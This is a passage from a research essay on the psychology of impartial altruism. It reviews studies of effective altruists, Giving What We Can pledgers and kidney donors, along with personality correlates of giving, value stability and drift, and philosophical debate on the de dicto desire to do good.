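The same 360 people answered questions about their moral values for *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism*. Both groups of altruists had wider moral circles than the public and agreed more with impartial beneficence. Effective altruists were more willing than the other two groups to accept harming some people to help a greater number, and they put less weight on traditional values such as returning favours and deferring to authority.

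Organ donors therefore seem to combine an unusually wide moral circle with otherwise fairly conventional values. If researchers counted impartial altruists using a test for utilitarianism, they would find effective altruists more easily than kidney donors.

Participants who valued family loyalty more were less inclined towards impartial and effective helping. But those who valued loyalty to their group more were *more* inclined towards it in all three samples, even though psychologists usually regard both kinds of loyalty as obstacles to impartiality. One possible explanation for the group result is that some people think of their group very broadly, as people who identify with all humanity do. Another is that group loyalty partly reflects a general willingness to contribute to something beyond one's own household. Neither explanation requires a loyal person to treat outsiders as equals,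 so group loyalty is not a reliable sign of impartiality.

### People who pledged a tenth of their income

In *Who gives?* (2023), Bloom, Matti Wilks and Jessica McCurdy compared people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge with other people from the same countries. A little over half of the 536 participants were pledgers. The participants came from six rich countries, including the United States, Germany and Australia, according to PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*.

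As predicted, pledgers had wider moral circles, enjoyed hard thinking more and were more willing to revise their beliefs when they saw new evidence. They also agreed more with both parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and were better at recognising fear in photographs of faces. They may have been less in favour of social hierarchies, but that result was tentative.

The researchers expected pledgers to be "maximisers", people who tend to search for the best possible option, but pledgers scored lower on this trait than the comparison group. PsyPost suggests that pledgers follow principles and care less about getting the best outcome for themselves. Someone who spends weeks choosing a charity may therefore put little effort into finding the best option when buying things for themselves.

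The study's result on empathy and compassion was inconclusive. An earlier summary of the study, reproduced by EA Market Testing, which studies how to encourage effective giving, reported no difference. This broadly agrees with Law and colleagues, who found that effective altruists were about as empathetic as the public on most measures. Both studies also found that the effective givers enjoyed hard thinking more than other people.

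Pledgers scored higher than the comparison group on open-minded thinking, while Law and colleagues found no clear difference between effective altruists and the public. Their study may have been too small to detect one. With 119 effective altruists and 176 members of the public, it would often miss a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The pledger study had nearly twice as many participants in the two groups compared and could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two studies also recruited different people, since calling oneself an effective altruist requires much less commitment than pledging a tenth of one's income.

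The findings on reading emotions also seem to conflict. Pledgers were better at recognising fearful faces, while effective altruists were worse at recognising emotions in written statements. These may be different skills, so the same person could be good at one and bad at the other. Until researchers give both tests to the same people, neither result supports a general claim about how well effective altruists understand others' feelings.

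### Honesty, humility and agreeableness

Psychologists can study people who have never joined a movement or donated an organ by comparing their personality traits with their choices in economic games. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies covering 51 traits and six types of game. The table shows the average correlations between some of these traits and helping or cooperating with other players, adjusted for measurement error in the questionnaires.

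| Trait | All games | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five version) | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO version) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Empathy | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Honesty-humility, one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, means being sincere, fair, modest and not greedy. The older Big Five model has no separate trait for it and defines agreeableness somewhat differently, which is why agreeableness appears twice. Extraversion, conscientiousness and a reflective style of thinking (−0.03) had almost no relationship with behaviour in the games. A preference for careful thought therefore doesn't seem to make people more generous in general.

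Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait affects behaviour only when the situation allows people to express it. In a dictator game, one player can exploit the other without consequences, so her willingness to exploit others matters a great deal. In an ultimatum game, the second player can only accept an offer or reject it and leave both players with nothing. She has no opportunity to exploit anyone, and her honesty-humility made almost no difference to whether she accepted (0.02).

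Even the correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in what people give in dictator games. One trait, social value orientation, predicted behavior equally well across all the games, but researchers usually measure it by asking people how they would divide money, so this is largely predicting one game from another. More than half of the results in the meta-analysis had never been published, and there was little sign that publication bias had inflated the averages.

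Other evidence also suggests that agreeableness makes a modest difference. *Personality and prosocial behavior*, a smaller meta-analysis of 15 experiments, found that agreeable people and those open to experience helped more. A newer analysis of more than 90,000 people, described in Neuroscience News' *The Psychology Behind Why Some People Give More Than Others*, found that agreeable people were more likely to donate money, while extraverts were more likely to volunteer.

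None of these traits measures impartiality. An honest, modest person who would never cheat another player may still leave everything to her children. People can also volunteer because they enjoy the company.

### Whether the traits came first

Nobody in these studies completed the tests before taking the pledge, joining the movement or donating an organ, so these experiences may have changed the traits that researchers found. Someone who spends five years among effective altruists will hear many arguments for caring about animals and for questioning her first reactions. A kidney donor may come to see herself as a caring person because she donated, and answer questions about empathy accordingly.

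Selection can also produce differences that have little to do with why people help. Hospitals assess would-be kidney donors psychologically and turn some away, which could explain part of the donors' low scores for psychopathic traits. Effective altruists who answer a survey on one of the movement's forums are probably more committed than those who have stopped visiting. A researcher who worked on *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community* notes that members could differ from the public because certain people join or because others leave. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring members' personalities over several years and recording who dropped out.

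The groups were also small. Law and colleagues had hoped for 319 people in each, and with only 65 organ donors they could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3. They excluded 87 of the 206 effective altruists who completed the survey. This was mostly a sensible precaution against careless or fraudulent answers, but it shows how hard it is to check who is answering an online survey. The pledger study did not measure income, so some of the differences between pledgers and other people may come from pledgers being richer or better educated.

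### Whether a personality test could find them

A trait can differ clearly between two groups and still be nearly useless for finding members of the rarer group. Suppose one adult in a thousand, roughly the upper end of the earlier estimate, would commit a tenth of her income to the most effective charities if she knew about the option. A researcher gives everybody a personality test and looks for these people in the top tenth of scores. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, how well this works depends on how far the altruists' average score is above the public's.

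| Altruists' lead, in standard deviations | Share of altruists in the top tenth | Altruists among people in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1 in 460 |
| 0.7 | 28% | 1 in 360 |
| 1 | 39% | 1 in 260 |
| 2 | 76% | 1 in 130 |

Honesty-humility probably belongs near the third row at best. If generosity follows a bell curve, the most generous thousandth of people are on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.20, their average lead in honesty-humility would be

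0.20 × 3.4 ≈ 0.7

A test for honesty-humility would therefore miss nearly three-quarters of these altruists, and more than 99% of the people it selected would not be altruists of this kind. A stricter cut-off would raise the proportion of altruists among the people selected but miss even more altruists.

Combining traits would better distinguish people who help impartially and effectively if each trait added new information. If these people scored half a standard deviation higher than others on each of five unrelated traits, they would score about 1.1 standard deviations higher on the five combined. Real traits overlap, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

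Personality could be more useful for comparing populations than for judging individuals. If people in one profession averaged half a standard deviation higher than the public on the disposition to give away a tenth of one's income, about one in 200 of them would reach a threshold that one in a thousand of the public reaches. The EA Survey post similarly says that a small difference in average personality can have a large effect on who joins the movement. Among people who have already joined, it reports only small associations between personality and how much they donate or which causes they support.

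A test would also need to allow for more than one kind of altruist. Requiring both high empathy and a high score on the Cognitive Reflection Test would exclude many organ donors because of their reasoning scores and many effective altruists because their empathy is ordinary. Asking people how much they have already given away would probably work better, since both groups reported giving about one standard deviation more than the public. But that question would miss people who would give generously if they were rich but have never had money to spare.

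## Whether it lasts: change over years and in response to argument

Most studies of altruism measure each person only once. Someone who scores high at 22 may not score high at 45, when she has children and a mortgage. People who control fortunes in twenty years will decide then what to do with them, so how long the disposition lasts matters as well as how common it is.

Psychologists say a trait has *rank-order stability* if the people who score highest in one year also tend to score highest years later, and *mean-level stability* if the population's average stays the same. Children in a school class keep roughly the same order of height as they grow, so their rank order is stable but their average is not. People might still lose a trait that is stable in both senses if they heard a good argument against it, moved to a new city or became rich. Surveys that follow people for a few years are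 weak evidence about a trait's *resistance to arguments and circumstances*, since few participants go through changes that large.

### The same people, years later

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz divides people's values into ten types. One of them, universalism, is concern for the welfare of all people and for nature. This is broader than universalism in the economists' sense, which is only about dividing money. Schwartz groups universalism with benevolence, or concern for people one is close to, as "self-transcendence".

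Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people who were between 20 and 28 at the start and completed the same questionnaire three times, at four-year intervals. Averaged over all ten values, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. The figures for universalism alone could be higher or lower. The sample includes only people who completed all three questionnaires, and those who dropped out may have changed more.

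Studies with larger samples of older people found similar results. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, studied 3,962 randomly selected New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 and found that their values were highly stable over three years, except that conservation values, such as tradition and security, became less stable among women after 50. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* looked at values more closely related to altruism, including materialism and unrestrained self-interest, in a national sample of 864 adults. These values were nearly as stable as personality traits over three years, though a third of the sample had stopped responding by the final round.

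*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that ratings of participants' values by people who knew them were no less stable over three years than the participants' own ratings. This is some evidence against the possibility that people give consistent answers because they have a fixed idea of themselves, even though their values have changed. If that were so, other people's ratings should change more than their own. But acquaintances can also be slow to notice a change, so this doesn't settle the question.

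Economic games provide some evidence about behaviour. The types of altruist that Bruhin and colleagues identified among Swiss students were stable over time.

### High scores are less stable than they look

A correlation of 0.7 is high for a psychological trait, but many people who score above a high cut-off would still fall below it when tested again. The table gives the share who would stay above it, if scores follow a bell curve.

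| Cut-off | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The average | 75% | 86% |
| One standard deviation above | 53% | 73% |
| Two standard deviations above | 32% | 59% |

With a correlation of 0.7 between two surveys four years apart, about 2.3% of people would be above the strictest cut-off in each survey, but only 0.7% would be above it in both. Others would replace those who had dropped below it, so the percentage could stay the same even though most of the people above the cut-off in the second survey had not been above it in the first.

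Some of this movement is measurement error. A person's answers vary with her mood and with how she reads a question. If two tests on the same day would correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.7 over four years would imply a correlation of about 0.88 between people's true values four years apart. In that case the right-hand column is more accurate, but even there about two-fifths of the highest scorers would drop below the cut-off.

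It is also hard to project these figures over a whole career. Suppose that the correlation is 0.77 over every four-year period, and that the changes in one period have nothing to do with those in the next. After 40 years, the correlation would be

0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

and a person's values at 25 would tell us almost nothing about her values at 65. But if each person has a lasting core of values, with temporary changes around it, the correlation would stop falling at some point and could stay high for life. An eight-year study can't show where that point is.

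### Whether people become more altruistic with age

Average values also changed in these studies, mostly in an encouraging direction. Vecchione and colleagues' participants valued self-transcendence more as they moved into their thirties, though they also valued power more. The participants in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* became less materialistic and self-interested, and more concerned with the groups they belonged to.

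These results seem to conflict with the Global Universalism Survey, in which older people gave slightly less to the more distant person. One explanation is that older people grew up in a different time and may have been less universalist when they were young too. The survey also suggested that living longer under democracy might make people slightly more universalist. Another explanation is that people become less selfish with age without becoming more impartial. Someone who has a child at 30 may care far more about that child than she has ever cared about anyone, which could raise her self-transcendence score even if she cares no more about strangers than before.

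### Drop-out among effective altruists

Effective altruists call it "value drift" when someone becomes less motivated to help others over time. A small annual loss adds up. If a share *d* of those still committed lose their commitment each year and none of them return, the share of the original group still committed after *t* years is (1 − *d*)ᵗ.

| Drop-out each year | Still committed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 35 years |
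|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 49% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 17% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.04% |

The best-known data on drop-out from effective altruism come from Joey Savoie's *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (2018), which reports what became of 38 people he met in his first year as an effective altruist. He classed 16 of them as roughly as committed as someone giving away half their income, and 22 as closer to someone giving a tenth. Five years later, nine of the 16 and eight of the 22 were still about as committed.

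Those losses equal about 11% and 18% a year. At the same rates, 32% of the more committed group and 13% of the less committed group would be left after ten years. But the groups are so small that the five-year figure for the more committed could easily have been anywhere from a third to three-quarters, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Savoie included only people he had stayed in touch with, which probably made retention look better than it was. However, he later estimated that about three-quarters of those who left the more committed group had only moved down to the level of the other group, so only about two of the 16 had dropped out completely.

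Drop-out was much lower among people who attended a weekend retreat held in 2014 by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. Six years later, several members of one team in the movement went through the list of 69 attendees and counted about ten (14%) who were no longer doing anything as demanding as giving away a tenth of their income, a loss of between 2% and 3% a year. None of the 14 people who attended as staff had clearly dropped out, and only one of the 24 speakers had. Nearly all of the losses were among the 30 or so other guests, of whom between a quarter and a third had left.

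Twenty of the 24 speakers were working for effective altruism organisations in 2020. They may have taken those jobs because they were unusually committed, but the jobs would also have made it harder to drift away, because most of their colleagues shared their values and leaving the movement would have meant finding other work. It is hard to know how many would have stayed committed if they had worked elsewhere, among people who had never heard of effective altruism.

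The movement's own surveys cover more people but can't follow individuals over time. About 1,500 people took the 2014 survey. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined in 2014 or earlier, which suggests that about 40% had left in four years. Some of the missing people may still have been in the movement but tired of surveys, which would make the estimate too high. It would be too low if many of the 885 had not taken the 2014 survey.

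### What pledgers' records show

Giving What We Can has better data, because it asks people who have pledged a tenth of their income to record their donations. In 2014 it estimated that roughly 5% of pledgers dropped out each year, but its later figures are much higher.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, analysed people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023. The share who recorded any donation fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The curve that he fitted to the data is

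P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52ᵗ

where *t* is the number of years since the pledge. It gives 59% in the first year, 44% a year later, 36% after two years, 29% after five and 28% after ten. Those who continued to record donations gave about $8,500 a year on average, and that amount stayed fairly steady.

Long-term estimates depend heavily on this levelling-off. If pledgers had continued to stop recording donations at their average rate over the first five years, only 14% would still be recording them after ten years, half as many as on Whitfield's curve. The curve fits well, but it rests on only ten years of data, and he assumes that it stays flat for another 25. Earlier pledge records suggest that people kept dropping out at between 2% and 6% a year after the initial fall. If 4% of the remaining donors stopped each year from the fifth year onwards, fewer than one pledger in ten would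 still be recording donations after 35 years.

About 65% of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donations that year. People can keep the pledge without recording their donations, so Whitfield also tried to find out what the non-recorders were doing. Giving What We Can surveyed non-recorders, but only about a tenth replied. Of those 48 people, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities. If the other non-recorders had been like them, most pledgers would have been donating.

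But people who have broken a pledge may not want to say so. Giving What We Can therefore contacted 50 of those who had not replied, first by email and then, for half of them, through LinkedIn. Six gave a figure for their donations to highly effective charities, and every figure was zero. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount, and Whitfield left them out. If none of the people who ignored the first survey had donated, about 5% of non-recorders did so, and the share of all pledgers who gave in 2023 was

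35% + 65% × 5% ≈ 38%

This estimate is based on only six people. Their answers are statistically compatible with a donation rate of up to 46% among those who ignored the first survey, which would raise the total to about 66%. Whitfield thinks the true figure is much nearer the lower end, because donors would have been more willing to reply. The records may also include some donations that never happened, since pledgers could report a monthly gift once and the system would keep counting it until they cancelled it.

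These percentages include anyone who gave something, even if it was less than a tenth of their income. In the movement's 2018 survey, about 40% of roughly 400 non-student pledgers reported giving too little to keep the pledge. The share among all pledgers was probably higher, because people who were no longer involved were less likely to take the survey.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* finds that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, although those who stay give more over time. People who first took a temporary "trial pledge" were much more likely to keep the full pledge. The trial may build a habit, or it may deter people who would have abandoned the full pledge anyway.

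The estimate is lower if it counts only lasting commitment. If 0.05–0.1% of adults in rich countries would sign the pledge once they knew about it, and about 40% of signatories give in a typical year, only 0.02–0.04% of adults in those countries would be giving to highly effective charities in line with a pledge that year.

### Losing the values or losing the means

Someone who stops giving may still care as much as before. Most of those who replied to Giving What We Can's follow-up survey said they intended to donate in future or had not had enough income in 2023. The records would count people as lapsed whether they cancelled their donations because they lost their job or can easily afford to give but have stopped thinking about people abroad. If they inherited a large sum, the first group would probably start giving again, but the second probably would not.

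Savoie found no single cause of drift, but many of the people he knew had changed after starting work, moving to another city, marrying or having children. Any of these can use up a person's money and time, but can also change whom she cares about most, so it is difficult to tell whether she does less because her circumstances changed or because her values did. Many of the people who drifted had been confident that they would stay altruistic, so people's predictions about themselves are unreliable.

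Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members of the movement. Most reported little drift. Those who did often mentioned burnout, competing values or losing touch with other effective altruists. People who had left altogether would have been harder to recruit, and they might have given different reasons, such as no longer finding the movement's arguments convincing.

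Losing touch with other altruists can be a result of drifting away from altruism as well as a cause. Someone who has begun to doubt that she should give away so much may stop going to meetings with people who still give that much. To find out how much contact matters, researchers would need to change it without changing anything else, for example by inviting a random half of new pledgers to a monthly dinner and comparing the two groups' donations five years later.

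Pledgers' own accounts suggest that outside influence is important but does not explain most of their giving. Giving What We Can asked them what they would have donated if they had never come across it. From their answers, Whitfield estimates that about a third of what they give would not have been donated without the organisation. Pledgers can't know what they would otherwise have done, and some may have exaggerated the organisation's influence to be polite. The estimate also leaves out the influence of friends, books and the rest of the movement, without which some of the other two-thirds might not have been given either.

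### What an argument can change

An argument for giving to distant strangers can work by correcting a mistaken belief or by making someone care more about strangers. Experiments have had more success correcting beliefs, and people who already want to do good have little reason to resist learning how. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow found that explanations changed people's choices more when the obstacle was a mistaken belief about overheads than when it was a preference for local charities.

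Asking people to do what was morally right made almost no difference to how they divided money in the Global Universalism Survey. But the request included no reasons to be impartial, so it did not test whether argument could persuade them.

People can also agree with an argument without acting on it. Many New York University students liked the case for effective altruism but ignored the newsletter. The same information can also affect people differently. The evidence in Karlan and Wood's fundraising letters seems to have encouraged large donors and put off small ones.

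The questionnaire experiments measured people's choices soon after they had read an explanation, and the effect of reading one can fade. If an effect halved every month, less than 2% of it would remain after six months. The correction of a factual mistake may last longer, because someone who has learned that overheads can pay for good work has no particular reason to return to her old belief. A stronger feeling of duty to strangers may fade sooner, because the people she knows and the things she wants also matter to her every day.

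Pledgers were convinced enough to promise to donate for the rest of their working lives, yet the share recording donations halves within five years. An argument that only produces agreement on a questionnaire would presumably have a less lasting effect. But keeping the pledge costs thousands of dollars a year, and some of those who stopped may still fully agree with the argument.

A small lasting effect could still matter for how many people reach a high threshold. Suppose an argument permanently raised everyone's altruism by a fifth of a standard deviation. The share of people above the old average would rise from 50% to 58%, while the share more than two standard deviations above it would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half. Everyone's rank would stay the same, so a panel study could find perfect rank-order stability even though the argument had made everyone more altruistic.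 This calculation assumes the argument affects everyone equally, which Karlan and Wood's results give reason to doubt.

Arguments can also lead people away from impartiality. A committed donor might read a defence of special duties to family and decide that she had been neglecting her own. Savoie did not count people as drifting if they only changed the cause they supported, for example from AI research to malaria nets. That seems right, since someone who moves her money because of new evidence may be as committed as ever. It is less clear how to count someone who gives less because she has found a better argument for doing so, since she is still willing to follow arguments even though her altruism hasn't lasted.

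### How much is trait and how much is company

People's general concern for others seems mostly to last, at least over the three to eight years that researchers have followed them. Costly and effective giving lasts much less well. Perhaps four in ten pledgers give in a typical year. People surrounded by other effective altruists seem to drop out far less than others. Selection explains some of that difference, but the reasons people give for drifting away suggest that being around other effective altruists also helps them stay.

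Whether this applies to people with vast resources depends on why the pledgers stopped. A fortune would remove the obstacle for those who couldn't afford to give, but those who stopped because their friends and daily concerns had changed might stop again, since sudden wealth would change both. A newly rich person might spend much more time with advisers, relatives and other rich people than with anyone who expected her to give the money away. None of these studies followed people through such a large change in their lives.

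## Wanting to do what is good, whatever it turns out to be

A person can give to the same cause for forty years without asking whether it is the best one. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both pay to restore a coral reef, and both believe this is the best use of their money. A friend then convinces them both that protecting children from lead poisoning matters more. Ruth moves her money to that cause, but Daniel keeps paying for the reef because he loves it.

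Philosophers would say that Ruth wants to do good *de dicto* and Daniel wants to do good *de re*. The sentence "she wants to do what is best" can mean that she wants to do the best thing, whichever thing that is (de dicto), or that she wants to do some particular thing, such as restoring a reef, which happens to be best (de re). Forethought adds that the de dicto motive could lead someone to try to find out what is best, knowing that the answer might change what she cares about. It need not be her only motive, or even a strong one.

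Switching charities doesn't show that someone has this motive. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible will move her money when she learns that another charity saves more, because doing so serves the aim she already had. The test is what she would do if she came to believe that saving lives wasn't what mattered most. Caviola and colleagues' participants paid to find out which of five charities was best, which shows an interest in facts about charities but may show nothing more.

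### Whether the motive is a fault

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people are not driven by a desire to do whatever is right. He began by observing that when good people change their minds about what is right, what they want to do usually changes too. In *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, Zhang (2021) retells Smith's example of a voter who plans to support the libertarians until someone persuades her that she should support the social democrats.

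Internalists, including Smith, think that her new judgment itself makes her want to vote that way, unless she is being irrational. Externalists think that a moral judgment moves people only when they also have a separate desire. Smith argued that this would have to be a desire to do whatever is right. But then a good person would care about her children, her friends and justice only because it was right to care about them. He wrote that, according to common sense, this is "a fetish or moral vice".

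He borrowed a phrase from Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save only one of two people, one of them his wife. If the man has to check that morality permits him to favour her, he has had "one thought too many". Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, replies that love and the desire to do what is right can work together. The husband may love his wife enough to rescue her without thinking about morality, and still want to do what is right. If he could reach her only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he ought to consider whether morality permits it. On this view, the general desire to do right limits what he does out of love without replacing that love.

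Bosco (2025) points out in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* that we don't normally consider it a fetish to want to do whatever is healthy. Bosco also describes Jonas Olson's suggestion that the de dicto motive is a safety device for when direct concern fails. For example, someone might invite a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make him so unhappy by leaving him out.

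Zhang defends Smith by defining a fetish as giving an object more attention than it deserves. A man who is in love with his shoes is a shoe fetishist even if he also loves other things, and Zhang argues that someone who cares about rightness itself is likewise a moral fetishist even if she also cares directly about people. The comparison works only if rightness doesn't deserve the attention. Defenders of the motive think it does, and their reason is clearest when a person has begun to doubt her own values. A judge might want, for its own sake, to make criminals suffer as much as they deserve. That desire gives him no reason to ask whether anyone deserves to suffer, but a desire to do what is right does. Aboodi, in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, similarly argues that good people have the de dicto motive as well as their more concrete concerns, because they sometimes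 need to re-examine even their most basic moral beliefs.

Smith's objection is about whether the motive is admirable, not how common it is. But the debate shows that people can follow moral arguments without having it. Bosco describes the philosopher James Dreier's model of a "morally suggestible" person, who comes to care directly about whatever she comes to believe is right. If someone convinced her that lead poisoning mattered more than reefs, she would start to care about lead poisoning for its own sake and move her money, just as Ruth did. But she might never look for such an argument. Someone deciding how to use a vast fortune would need to look, unless other people brought the arguments to her.

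### Altruists who won't reconsider

Someone can be an impartial altruist without wanting to do whatever is best, and vice versa. A utilitarian might give away half her salary, count every person and animal equally, and always choose the option that prevents the most suffering, but refuse to read critics of utilitarianism. If she learned that fairness mattered as well as suffering, she would go on minimising suffering, because that is what she cares about. She could still get the highest possible score for expansive altruism, effectiveness-focus and impartial beneficence.

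The reverse case is a retired teacher whose reading of ethics has so far persuaded her that people's duties are to their family and village. She would score low on all three scales, but a good enough argument for helping strangers would change her mind.

High scores on altruism scales are therefore only indirect evidence of the de dicto motive. They may still be some evidence, since people with unusual moral views have often changed their minds at least once to reach them. Evidence on whether committed altruists are unusually open-minded is mixed, and open-mindedness questionnaires mostly measure how people treat evidence in general. Someone can readily admit she was wrong about nuclear power without ever wondering whether she has the right aims.

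The difference affects any final count. Suppose that 1% of people are committed impartial altruists and that 10% would change their aims if they learned that something else was better. If the two traits are unrelated, 0.1% of people have both, but the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 1%. It also isn't obvious that we should count only people with both traits. The utilitarian will do what is best if her present view is correct, and the teacher will do it if her reading eventually leads her to the correct view and her wish to act on it is strong enough.

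### What people might make of moral reflection

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought essay, doubt that many people have the motive. They suspect that most people today would have one of three attitudes to open-ended reflection on what is good:

- They would find the idea confusing or senseless.
- They would expect reflection to leave their present views much as they are.
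- They would see the person they might become after long reflection as alien, and wouldn't want to be like that.

They present this as a suspicion and cite no survey. They also observe that people don't generally act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality or especially keen to learn more. However, a surprising number of people who read their drafts were much more optimistic, and thought that in the right conditions even a dictator would work out what makes the future valuable and work to produce it.

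The share of people with each attitude would matter a good deal, because only two of the attitudes are clear obstacles to starting to reflect. Someone who expects her views to survive reflection has little reason to refuse it, and she might be surprised by the result. Someone who finds her reflective self alien does have a reason to refuse, and someone who finds the idea senseless may not understand what she is being offered.

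In the Global Universalism Survey, asking people to do what was morally right barely changed how they divided money. This is some indirect evidence that people expect reflection to change little. Someone who thinks she already does what she ought to do will rarely feel a need to investigate, though she may simply never have heard a good argument against her view.

People's present lack of interest in moral inquiry is limited evidence of how they would act if they had more money and advanced AI. Someone with $50 to give has little to gain from a year of reading ethics. The stakes would be far higher for someone with a fortune, and advanced AI could do much of the reading. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI could make reflection much easier, but they expect many people to limit which of their views are open to question. They compare this to politicians, who usually choose advisers who share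 their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example of a birthday present to show why even a thoughtful person might ignore the result of reflection. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a gift, and you suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would want to spend the money differently, because you could no longer justify favouring your partner over anyone else. Most people would presumably still buy the gift. They might not accept the argument even if their reflective selves came back to explain it, since an argument that would persuade them after millions of years of thought may mean little to them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

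The dispute between internalists and externalists also matters for what people would do after reflecting. If externalists are right, people could discover what is best and feel no wish to do it. If internalists are right, discovering what is best would give people some motivation to do it, but those who foresaw this might prefer not to find out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest something like this may already happen when people avoid hearing about their obligations to give to charity.

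### Whether people want to become more moral

If people wanted to do whatever is good, one might expect many of them to want to be better people. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin tested whether people want this in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020). They asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to rate the same traits and say how much they wanted the participants to change.

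Participants had less desire to change moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. According to *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?*, a newsletter article about the research, only about 9% prioritized becoming more compassionate and 3% becoming more moral in general.

One explanation is that people think they are already honest and kind enough. Sun and Goodwin adjusted for how participants rated their current traits and still found less desire to change moral traits than other traits, so this can't be the whole explanation unless people who rate themselves equally on two traits see less need to improve the moral one. People who knew the participants also wanted them to change less in moral traits than in other traits. But participants' ratings of a trait were less closely tied to whether they wanted to improve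 it when the trait was moral. People who rated themselves as unproductive tended to want to become more productive, while those who rated themselves as unfair were not as likely to want to become fairer.

Jonathan Berman, who led the study of charity ratings, has since worked with Sun on how people prioritise morality. In London Business School's *People don't prioritise morality*, he said that we want other people to be good but don't seem very interested in improving ourselves.

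These findings are only loosely linked to the de dicto motive. Ruth might be content with her character and still move her money whenever she heard a better argument. And a man who wants to become more compassionate has already decided that compassion is good, so his wish is de re. Washington University in St. Louis' *Motivations for taking the moral high ground* describes a later study by Sun and others, in which 952 people answered questions about changes that would make them morally better. Compassion was the most common goal, and people were most motivated to make a change when they thought it would improve their own well-being. Most of them evidently had a ready answer to what would make them better, whereas someone with the de dicto motive might also want to know whether her answer was right.

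### Whether people think there is anything to find out

A person who thinks moral questions have no right answers may see no point in looking for any. *The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008) reports three experiments on whether people regard morality as objective. In the first, 50 Princeton students rated their agreement with 26 statements about morality, social convention, taste and fact, and said whether each was true, false or an opinion. The researchers then told them that someone else disagreed with some of their answers. Students who called a statement true and said the other person was surely mistaken counted as fully objectivist about it.

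On this measure, students treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific facts, and as clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports a similar pattern in two further studies, in which younger people saw morality as less objective than older people did. But the average hides large differences between moral statements. *Objectivism, relativism and squatters* (2008), a blog post about Goodwin and Darley's work, quotes these results:

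| Moral statement | Average agreement (1 to 6) | Share calling it true |
|---|---|---|
| Opening fire on a crowd is bad | 5.79 | 68% |
| Robbing a bank is bad | 5.77 | 61% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.72 | 58% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% |
| Giving to charity anonymously is good | 5.42 | 36% |

Participants agreed strongly with all five statements. One was about donating a significant proportion of one's income to charity, but only about a third of participants regarded it as true. If people tend to see the value of giving as a matter of opinion, they may see little reason to investigate how much they should give or to whom.

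Students could also respond to the disagreement by saying that they might be mistaken and the other person correct, but hardly any did. This is weak evidence that they lacked open-mindedness, because the researchers had deliberately picked statements that each student felt strongly about. Even a very open-minded person may be sure that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for a holiday. A better test would have used questions on which thoughtful people disagree, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

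*Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) argues that earlier studies often failed to measure belief in objective moral truth. For example, participants might say that neither side of a disagreement was mistaken simply because they were unsure of the answer, and many questionnaires gave no suitable option to people who thought that morality depends on culture. Pölzler and Wright therefore explained the difference between a moral judgment and a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants understood it. One of their questions asked whether morality is most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or exclamations such as "Yeah!".

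Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's. These results may differ from Goodwin and Darley's because the questions were better, though a long explanation can also change how people think about the subject. Studies are also hard to compare because researchers have used terms such as "objectivism" and "relativism" inconsistently, as Moss (2025) notes in *Signaling intolerance*.

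If Pölzler and Wright are right that most people don't believe in objective moral truth, the de dicto motive may be less common than it would otherwise be. A woman who thinks that an act is wrong only if she believes it is wrong can learn what is right by consulting her present opinions. But if she thinks the right act is the one she would favour if she were better informed and had thought more carefully, she still has something to find out, even though it isn't an objective fact. Someone who does believe in objective moral truth may be certain that he already knows it. Goodwin and Darley found that people who based their ethics on religion were more objectivist, and some of them might see an open-ended search for what is good as a lack of faith.

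### Taking advice on moral questions

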